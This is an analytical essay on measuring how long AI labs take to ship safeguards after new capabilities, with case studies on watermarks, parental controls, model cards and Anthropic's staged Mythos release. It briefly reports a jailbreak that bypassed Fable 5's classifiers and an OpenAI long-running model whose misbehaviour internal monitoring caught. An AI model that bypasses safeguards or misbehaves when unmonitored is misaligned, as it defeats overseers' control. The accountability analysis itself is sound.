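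The counterpart's date also needs a careful definition, as drug regulation shows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes lets a company sell a drug on preliminary evidence, provided that the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Researchers who study these trials face much the same measurement problem. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 86 required trials for conditions other than cancer. The estimated median time from approval was 39.4 months to the trial's completion and 52.5 months to publication of the results. Using the publication date instead of the completion date therefore adds more than a year to the median lag.

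The observer should also record any date the company promised, in the original wording. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* found that 54 of 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021 were late. Deadlines can also be revised. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance* examined 30 approvals that had waited unusually long for confirmation and classed 22 as on time, but 12 of those 22 were on time only under a revised schedule. Some promises give no date. In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a model card was "forthcoming", which would have been true however long the card took to appear.

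Sources may also disagree about the facts. miclchen found the time for outside testing of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models listed as 15 days in the system card and three weeks in METR's own report. Each date in the record should therefore come with its source.

### Calculating the lag

The release lag is the date the counterpart became available minus the date the capability did. It is negative if the counterpart came first. Take an invented lab with five pairs:

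| Pair | Counterpart | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shipped | 0 |
| B | Shipped | 3 |
| C | Shipped | 8 |
| D | Still missing | More than 12 |
| E | Still missing | More than 24 |

The average lag of the shipped counterparts is (0 + 3 + 8) / 3, or about 3.7 months. This average leaves out the lab's two worst cases. Perversely, it would have improved to 1.5 months if the lab had never finished counterpart C.

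Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know only that these patients survived for at least a certain time. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Survival Analysis Part I* explains. In terms of releases, the formula is:

S(t) = S(previous t) × (1 − d / n)

S(t) is the estimated share of counterparts still missing t months after the capability came out. The number of counterparts that shipped at exactly t months is d, and n is the number that the observer was still following, and that had not shipped, just before then. The calculation starts with a share of 1 and takes one step for each lag at which something shipped:

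| Lag in months | Missing just before (n) | Shipped (d) | Share still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |

The median lag is 8 months, the point at which the share first falls to one half or less. This is more than twice the average lag of the counterparts that shipped. The same calculation can include negative lags if it starts from the most negative one.

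In this example, an observer could have got the same median by sorting the five lags, with the missing ones last, and taking the middle one. Kaplan–Meier becomes more useful when some launches are recent. Suppose a sixth capability came out a month ago and its counterpart has not appeared. Treating that counterpart as permanently missing would be unfair, but ignoring it would waste information. Kaplan–Meier includes it in the step at 0 months and leaves it out of the later ones, so the share still missing after 8 months is 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3, or about 0.42. Treating it as permanently missing would have given 0.5.

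This works only if the counterparts the observer stops tracking would have shipped at about the same rate as the others. *General Internet service assessment by latency including partial measurements*, which applies the method to network delays, calls this condition non-informative censoring. A cancelled project violates it because it will never ship. If the lab had cancelled counterpart D after two months and the observer had stopped counting it then, the share missing after 8 months would have dropped from 0.4 to 0.27, and the lab would have benefited from cancelling. A cancelled counterpart should therefore stay in the count as permanently missing.

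Five pairs are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of the lab's releases, an observer could say with about 94% confidence only that the lab's median lag was between 0 and some unknown figure above 24 months. Real pairs provide even less information, because one overworked team may delay several counterparts to the same model.

### Which pairs are informative

A pair is evidence about motive only if sincere and insincere labs would probably have handled it differently, which is the likelihood ratio again. That requires a counterpart that was feasible when the capability came out, that the company could ship without anyone else's agreement, and that earned it little. Some typical cases:

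| Counterpart | Feasible at launch? | Under the company's control? | Earns much? | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on safety tests already completed | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| Free detector for the model's images | Often | Yes | No | Fairly high |
| Security tool sold to businesses | Often | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Labelling standard for all image generators | Yes | No | No | Low |
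| Guarantee that a model can never deceive anyone | No | No | Possibly | None |

A security tool that sells well is weak evidence that a lab is sincere, because a cynical lab would want to launch it too. If such a tool is late, it was probably hard to build, since the lab was losing sales every month it was delayed. Lateness counts more against a lab when the tool was easy to build and unprofitable. Publicity should count as a form of profit, so a free tool launched with a press tour is less informative than one quietly added to the documentation.

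The best evidence may come from counterparts that help competitors. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring AI labs to release a small "analog" of every frontier model for researchers, along with the analog's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training scripts. A lab could do this without anyone's permission and would probably earn little from it. The paper allows one to three months after the main model's deployment, partly so that the lab can first apply safeguards to the main model. A short lag is therefore the right target for this pair, and a lab that released both models at once might have neglected something more urgent.

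### Other explanations for a lag

Technical difficulty is the obvious innocent explanation for a lag, and the best check is to compare rivals that faced the same problem. A lag of 8 months is unremarkable if two rivals took 7 and 9, but it needs explaining if they took 1 and 2. The comparison can mislead, because all the labs may be neglecting the same problem, and a company that solves it second may be quicker only because it could copy the first. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a system card, difficulty was a poor explanation because, as Fortune noted, leading labs typically publish one alongside a frontier model.

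According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four companies said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. Only some of them, especially Anthropic, published decent evidence for their safeguards against misuse. A table of dates would not show this difference.

Comparisons over time need a baseline too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between a model family's release and the publication of medical studies about it. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. That rise alone isn't evidence of growing neglect, because a family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter even if researchers don't change what they study. Had the mix of families stayed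 as it was in 2023, the average would have reached a baseline of nearly 33 months, well above the actual figure. Release lags are biased in a different way, because a capability from 2023 can already have a lag of three years, while one from last month can have a lag of only one month. Treating the current lags of a lab's latest counterparts as final would make almost any lab appear to be improving.

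Regulation can lead companies across an industry to publish at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The law is enough to explain that timing, so an observer would learn more from what each company had published before it expected a deadline, or from anything it published beyond what the law required.

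Staffing is a better excuse for a company of forty people, which may have nobody free to finish a detector, than for a company with thousands of employees, which has decided they should work on something else. That decision is evidence about the larger company's priorities, even if its detector team did its best.

### Gaming the measure

Rosenstock distinguishes stated commitments from "natural" signals, which organisations give off through their ordinary business. Release order is useful mainly as a natural signal. Once companies know that someone is scoring it, they can choose the order for effect.

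The easiest way for a lab to game the measure is to release a token counterpart on launch day, such as a detector that misses most images or a safety report without results. A lab can also call its launch a preview, or move staff from unscored safeguards to scored ones. To guard against token counterparts, the observer can set a minimum standard in advance and date the counterpart from the day it meets that standard. For a detector, the standard might be to catch 90% of the model's images while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of real photographs. Testing the detector again six months later would show whether the lab had maintained it.

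Safeguards built into a model need a different check. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies report safety tests from before and after they apply safeguards, and finds that most report only one or the other. The first result shows how dangerous the model is without safeguards, and the difference between the two shows how much the safeguards reduce that danger. If a model carries out 80% of harmful requests before a safeguard is applied and 78% after, the safeguard does little, whenever the company released it.

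Some gaming of the score would still do good, because safeguards that work protect people whatever the lab's motive. The score would then measure sincerity less accurately, though it might be more useful as an incentive.

### The case for releasing early

The procedure assumes that protection should come first, or at least quickly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, disputes this. It contrasts two views of how AI develops. In one, weak systems suddenly give way to a world-changing one, so labs should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI says it took this approach when it initially held back GPT-2. In the other view, which the company now favours, each system is one step in a continuous series, and labs make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative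 deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

A short lag between a model's release and its safeguards may not always be better than a long one. Three months after launch, a lab can design a misuse detector by studying what people have tried, instead of guessing beforehand. If the later detector is much better, a sincere lab might choose to wait for it. A long delay to the model itself could also do harm, because the public would have less time to adapt before an even stronger model arrived. An observer who credits labs for every delay may be rewarding them for learning less from how people use their models.

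OpenAI has since provided evidence for part of this argument. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved monitoring and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI might not have found these failures if it had kept the model out of use. But it found them through monitored use inside the company, so they support gradual release much better than early public release. The new safeguards also came before wider access, as Bostrom recommended.

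In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz agreed with iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, given proper precautions. His main condition is that a lab must use it partly to work out when to stop. He also thinks a lab can be bolder when it keeps a model on its own computers, since it has better options if something goes wrong. He doubts that progress is smooth, suggesting that several past models, including GPT-4 and o1, may have been sudden jumps. He fears that a future jump could make safety methods fail just when failures become more dangerous. Supporters and critics of iterative deployment can both cite OpenAI's long-running model, because its new kinds of failure emerged only in use, but OpenAI had not anticipated them in its tests.

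Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of AI spending and to bring OpenAI capital and attention. An early release can therefore serve a lab that wants money as well as one that wants to learn about misuse, so it is poor evidence of either motive. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, had criticised the burden of proof in the company's statement. He argued that it subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A lab that followed this rule would rarely have to delay a release, because evidence that strong often comes only after the harm.

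The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In its statement, OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and says it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools the AI had developed. The dispute is largely about how dangerous a model must be before protection has to come first.

An outsider can also check whether a lab is really releasing models in order to learn from their use (iterative deployment). Such a lab should start with few users, publish what it discovers and have the resulting safeguard ready when the next model launches. The lag between launch and safeguard should therefore shrink from model to model for the same kind of harm. Detectors that arrive 6 months late for one model, 3 months late for the next and on time for the third fit that pattern, but lags of 6, 6 and 9 months don't. Iterative deployment doesn't excuse a late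 report on tests that the lab finished before launch, because the lab already had those results without public use.

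## Which safeguards and public benefits shipped after the capability, or never?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and teachers soon wanted to know whether a student or a chatbot had written an essay. Software that detects chatbot writing would be a counterpart to ChatGPT. OpenAI has since launched and withdrawn one detector and held back another for years, so the lag between ChatGPT and its counterpart depends heavily on what counts as shipping.

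### Detecting AI-written text

Two months after ChatGPT, OpenAI released a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell human writing from AI writing. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if AI had written one essay in ten, a flag would be right only about 24% of the time (0.026 / (0.026 + 0.081)). OpenAI published the error rates at launch, asked for feedback, and withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023 because of its low accuracy. Measured by launch date, this safeguard came two months after the capability, but an observer who had set a minimum standard of accuracy beforehand would have counted it as missing.

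A watermark can be more accurate because the developer adds a detectable pattern to the text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among plausible next words, usually with a random number. With a watermark, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced. The method needs places where several words would do equally well, so it works poorly on short or factual passages and can't mark the answer to "2 + 2 =" at all.

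Editing damages a watermark quickly. Suppose each word choice depends on the four preceding words, and someone replaces a quarter of all the words at random. The detector can recognise a choice only if the chosen word and the four before it all survive, which happens with probability 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a co-author of OpenAI's classifier announcement, proposed a watermark of this kind in 2022. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI staff had debated the project for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. One person told the newspaper that release was "just a matter of pressing a button."

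OpenAI gave its reasons the same day, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put sound and pictures first because many people considered them riskier. The text watermark was highly accurate, but users could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

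The rival explanation is commercial. Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of OpenAI's surveys, in which people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text and a competitor did not.

Google faced the same technical problem and shipped earlier. On May 14, 2024, it began watermarking text from the Gemini app and website with a method called SynthID, about 14 months after it opened its first chatbot, Bard, to the public. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) acknowledges that translation or thorough rewriting can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. OpenAI had cited the same weakness, but Google released its watermark anyway. Google also had evidence that the watermark would not spoil its product. Its researchers compared user ratings of about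 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

Google's early start is less impressive because the public still can't check Gemini's text for the watermark. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, customers asked whether text from Google's programming interface (API) was watermarked. One reply said it was not, but a later reply corrected this and said it was. Another confirmed that no public tool could detect the watermark in text from Google's hosted models. The public checks in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* cover images, video and audio. A student who used Gemini therefore had little reason to fear that a teacher would find the watermark. The watermark probably drove away few users,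 so a cynical company could have added it too.

Google's decision to give the method away is better evidence. It promised in May 2024 to publish the code "later this summer" and did so in October, about a month late. Anthropic's watermark is a version of this method. Helping competitors may have been good business as well as a sacrifice, because if users leave for whichever chatbot doesn't mark its text, Google gains when its rivals mark theirs too.

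### What changed when the law required it

On August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act began to require providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. The European Commission had published a voluntary code on June 10 for meeting such duties, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). OpenAI announced its support a day later in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Google and Anthropic signed in July. Massin (2026) announced Google's decision in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

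Anthropic announced on August 14 that future Claude models would watermark their text, and gave the law as its reason. It would do this worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic committed to marking text from the first day for any model launched in the EU from August 2, but said only that a detection tool would come "soon". Information Age found reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions over the watermark. These few complaints can't confirm OpenAI's survey, but they suggest that the worry behind it was reasonable.

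OpenAI followed on October 5, saying it would add a watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over the following weeks, but only in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API customers anywhere could switch it on, but only approved researchers and expert organisations could use the detector. At a target of 1% false alarms, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of passages twice as long. If one passage in ten carried the watermark, a flag on a 200-token passage would be correct about 90% of the time, compared with 24% for the 2023 classifier. Detection fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words.

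This announcement came 46 months after ChatGPT's launch and about 38 months after a watermark was ready, according to the Journal's sources. The watermark OpenAI eventually shipped had much the same weaknesses it had cited in 2024. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still described the technology as early, with significant limitations. OpenAI shipped it anyway once the law had arrived, and switched it on by default only where the law applied.

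This looks bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't quite settle the company's motive. A company that wanted to keep its users and one that sincerely thought text watermarks did more harm than good would both have waited for the law and then done the minimum. The survey makes the commercial explanation more plausible, while OpenAI's stated concern for second-language writers gives some support to the sincere one. OpenAI said it was putting pictures and sound first, so its record on those helps to check its account.

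### Marks on pictures, video and voices

OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 3 in October 2023. Early in 2024 it began attaching signed information about each picture's origin, using the industry standard C2PA. Taking a screenshot removes this information. By May 2024 OpenAI also had a classifier that recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images in internal tests and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images not made by AI. This was far better than its text classifier, but OpenAI offered it only to approved testers, such as research labs and journalism nonprofits.

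OpenAI released a public tool for checking images on May 19, 2026, when it also adopted Google's SynthID for images (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). This was 31 months after DALL·E 3 came out, and OpenAI had said in 2024 that it wanted outsiders to find out where the classifier failed. It had good reasons to begin with a trial for selected users, because some edits reduced the classifier's accuracy, it flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators, and forgers can use a public tool to alter a picture until it passes. Still, two years is a long trial. OpenAI did act sooner on pictures than on text, as it said it would.

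Some watermarks and provenance labels shipped with the product. Google announced its Veo model and the SynthID watermark for its videos on the same day, and from that day it watermarked every Veo video made on VideoFX. OpenAI promised in May 2024 to attach C2PA metadata to videos from its Sora model once it launched broadly, and did so that December. These cases show that a lab can have a safeguard ready at launch when it plans for one. But Google did not announce its portal for checking SynthID marks, described in *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025), until May 2025, a year after it began marking Veo videos.

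OpenAI built a watermark for its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, but held back a wide release. The model can imitate a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 but didn't announce it until March 2024, as a preview for a small group of partners, with the watermark already in the audio. In its May 2026 post on content provenance, OpenAI mentioned the watermark again but no wider release.

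OpenAI said it held the model back because of the risk of misuse, even though companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning. A cynical company might have done the same to avoid a scandal, particularly after a fake recording of President Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire two months earlier. OpenAI also still earned money from the model by using it to produce the preset voices in its products. But the case is better evidence of restraint than most of the others, because OpenAI gave up sales when no law required it to.

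OpenAI could watermark audio by May 2024, but it didn't announce SynthID watermarks for audio from ChatGPT and its API until July 31, 2026. The preset voices it sold can't impersonate a chosen victim, so they needed watermarks less urgently. That would justify dealing with Voice Engine first, but it explains a gap of more than two years less well.

### Training on creators' work

Writers, artists and musicians want a say in whether companies train models on their work. On May 7, 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let them state whether the company could use their work in training. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, gave the promised date as "by 2025". Musicians and other creators immediately objected that the offer did nothing about work OpenAI had already copied.

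OpenAI missed the date. In August 2024 a spokesperson said the tool was "still in development", and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) found that OpenAI had not mentioned it since. No public sign of a release has appeared in the nearly two years after that article. BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) notes that OpenAI did publicly release other products, Sora and the reasoning model o1, in December 2024.

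OpenAI could plausibly have failed to deliver its opt-out tool because it was too hard to build. The company said the tool would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources. It would have to recognise a photograph that strangers had cropped and reposted on a thousand websites, and decide who owned it. However, one former employee's account suggests that OpenAI put little effort into the tool. Tsai (2025), in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*, quotes the former employee, who told TechCrunch, "I don’t think it was a priority", and who couldn't remember anyone working on it. A hard project can be equally late whether many people work on it or nobody does, so for an outsider this testimony is better evidence of OpenAI's effort than the missing release date.

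OpenAI did offer cruder controls than Media Manager. Since August 2023, website owners have been able to block the program that collects pages for training, but this doesn't help a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Even a working Media Manager would have had limits. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, told TechCrunch that most creators would never hear of it and that OpenAI would use it to defend exploiting their work. If he is right, the tool's absence is harder to explain by cynicism alone, because a purely cynical company might have quickly shipped a poor version to help it in court.

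EU law did produce one public benefit in this area. OpenAI publishes summaries of its general-purpose models' training content because, it says, the AI Act requires them. A summary is much easier to produce than a tool that recognises everybody's work, so the contrast doesn't prove that OpenAI acts only when the law requires it. The summaries also don't let anyone opt out.

Sora 2, the video app OpenAI released at the end of September 2025, raised a related problem with people's likenesses. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice described as "foolishness", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI stopped depictions of King in mid-October, less than three weeks after the release, and let representatives of other dead public figures request the same. But it could have asked estates for permission before launch, and it already required permission from living people for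 the app's videos to depict them. It had evidently considered consent and chosen a rule that allowed more videos.

### Protections for minors

Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same week. In December, days after families in Texas filed another lawsuit, it announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls in the first quarter of 2025. It launched an activity report for parents on schedule that March. In November 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

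OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025, about 34 months after it released ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine had sued the company on August 26 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI said that day that parental controls would come soon, and a week later it promised them within a month. In January 2026 it began using software to estimate users' ages so that it could apply stricter settings to accounts that probably belonged to minors.

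Parental controls were a familiar feature of games and phones long before 2022. The companies could have built them without anyone else's agreement, and the controls earn little or no money, so the long wait is fairly informative about the companies' sincerity. OpenAI released its controls five weeks after the lawsuit, so unless work was already well advanced, difficulty doesn't explain the previous 33 months. A better excuse is that OpenAI did not foresee how many teenagers would confide in a general-purpose chatbot. This excuse is weaker for Character.AI, which built its product for long, personal conversations.

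Once families had sued, protections also reduced the companies' legal risk, so releasing them is much weaker evidence of motive. Even the ban on open-ended chats, which must have lost Character.AI some users, came a day after senators introduced a bill to forbid AI companions for minors. Yet a sincere company would also act quickly on learning that a child had died. To separate concern for children from fear of liability, an outsider would need to know when each company first learned of the danger and what it did before anybody sued. Release dates can't show this, though internal messages might.

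On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier that helps reviewers find images of child sexual abuse, with a separate signal for images that AI may have generated (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI listed it as generally available, although only approved organisations can use it, which shows how loosely companies use the language of release. The restriction makes sense, since offenders could otherwise test their images against the classifier. Its release after the capability is only weak evidence against OpenAI's sincerity, because the law tightly limits who may hold the images needed to build and check such a tool, so a lab can't develop one entirely on its own.

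### Models and their safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release, and a week later Google still had not published a card (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

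The delay is more informative because Google said it had run the tests before the release, which rules out the explanation that it had no results to report. Google had also promised such documents three times: at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House pledge covered every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time, and Google was advertising 2.5 Pro as its most capable model.

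Haste is the most likely rival explanation. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that companies were under more pressure than before to be first. But haste doesn't excuse a company that says safety guides its releases, because it means the company put the launch ahead of the document. Google's "experimental" label for the release is a slightly better defence, though Google weakened it by letting the public use the model. That year, OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool.

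A case from 2026 is harder to judge. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends more computation on each question. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, asked about these evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations before launch.

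A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, though Google had not confirmed this. If Gallagher is right, subscribers used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. Part of the jump in the score must have come from the extra computation, so the score alone doesn't prove that the underlying model was new.

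Few people would care about the seven-day lag if Google had said that the card was a week away. Google's two answers are more revealing than the lag. If the old evaluations were enough, it's odd that Google ran more, and if it ran more, it could have published the results at launch. There may still be an innocent explanation, since a press officer may not know what the testing team has done.

### What the pairs are worth

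These cases are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because they are the ones journalists and campaigners noticed, and people rarely write articles about safety documents that appear on time. OpenAI features most often partly because it makes many kinds of product and publishes dated updates about them. A company that made no promises and gave no explanations would hardly appear here. A fair comparison would need to apply the fixed rule for choosing pairs, described earlier, to every company over the same years.

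Individual pairs can still be informative when the safeguard or public benefit was feasible at launch, under the company's control and unprofitable. The lags below are measured from the capability's first public release, except for Voice Engine, which has had only a limited preview.

| Capability | Counterpart | Release lag | Value as evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's text watermark | 46 months to the EU announcement; off by default elsewhere | Medium: OpenAI could have shipped it earlier, but may have doubted its benefit |
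| Google's chatbot, March 2023 | Text watermark | 14 months | Fairly low: it preceded the legal duty, but the public can't check the text |
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Public image checker | 31 months | Medium: OpenAI had an accurate classifier by May 2024 |
| Veo, May 2024 | Video watermark | None | Fairly low: it cost Google little |
| Voice Engine, March 2024 (preview) | Audio watermark | None | Fairly high, because OpenAI also gave up sales |
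| Models trained on creators' work, by November 2022 | Media Manager | Missing after 48 months | Medium: hard to build, but apparently a low priority |
| Character.AI, September 2022 | Separate model for teenagers | 27 months | Fairly high for the wait, low for the release after lawsuits |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Parental controls | 34 months | Fairly high for the wait, low for the release after a lawsuit |
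| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card | About 3 weeks | High: Google said it had already done the tests |
| Deep Think update, February 2026 | New published evaluation | 7 days if Gallagher is right | Uncertain until Google says which model it used |

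## What did giving Claude Mythos to defenders first show?

In April 2026, Anthropic reversed the usual order of release by giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that defend software about two months before the public could use anything comparable from Anthropic. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use. Measured from the public release, the counterpart had a negative lag. Nobody disputes this, but a company could choose this order for reasons that have little to do with protecting anyone.

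### From February to June

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had its first models of this class in February. The public heard about them on April 7, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

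Anthropic said it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models this capable, once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It promised to report publicly within 90 days and did so after 45, on May 22. Anthropic wrote in that update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

Eighteen days later, on June 9, Anthropic released one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which both came out that day, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, or most kinds of request about biology and chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 didn't have this block on cybersecurity, and Anthropic released it only to the Glasswing partners. By then, the partners included some of the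 about 150 organisations that Anthropic had begun adding a week earlier.

### The government's intervention

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

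The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Anthropic tested the report's examples and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

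On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards before broad release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

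Anthropic had no choice about Fable 5's 19-day absence, so the absence is not evidence of what the company would give up for safety. Later release dates are also hard to interpret. In September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then it was coordinating with the government over who could use the less restricted models, so an outsider can't tell whose caution led to the restriction.

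The nine weeks from April 7 to June 9 are a better but imperfect test. Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with US officials when it announced the model. But it has described the restriction as its own decision, and no public order required it.

### Four explanations

Anthropic says defenders needed time and the public version needed safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. But people without that interest have raised the possibility too. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the caution may be justified but that there are also "elements of a publicity stunt". Gary Marcus said the insiders' warnings in November may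 have had the same motive.

Two other explanations are that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely, and that it wanted to give large partners an advantage. The four explanations predict somewhat different things:

| Explanation | Price | Partners | Length of delay | Change before general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting defenders | Free or cheap for defenders | Whoever maintains widely used software, rich or poor | Until safeguards work or the worst flaws are fixed | Better safeguards, many patches |
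| Marketing | Unimportant | Famous names | Short enough to release the model while it still leads | Safeguards that sound good and bother few customers |
| Scarce computing power | High, to limit use | Few, and able to pay | Until chips arrive or the model is cheaper to run | Lower costs or more capacity |
| Advantage for large partners | One that large companies can afford | Big customers and distributors | As long as it benefits them | Nothing in particular |

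### Price and computing power

Once the credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic correctly described this as less than half the earlier price, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* pointed out that it was still twice the price of Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview therefore cost about five times as much as Opus 4.8.

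If Anthropic had been waiting for chips or for a cheaper model, we would expect a high price followed by a 60% cut. Capacity was clearly tight in June. Ordinary subscriptions included Fable 5 for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for it separately until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

But those rules also show how a company can sell a model when chips are scarce, by charging more and limiting use. Anthropic didn't do this in April, when it could have offered Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $125 per million tokens.

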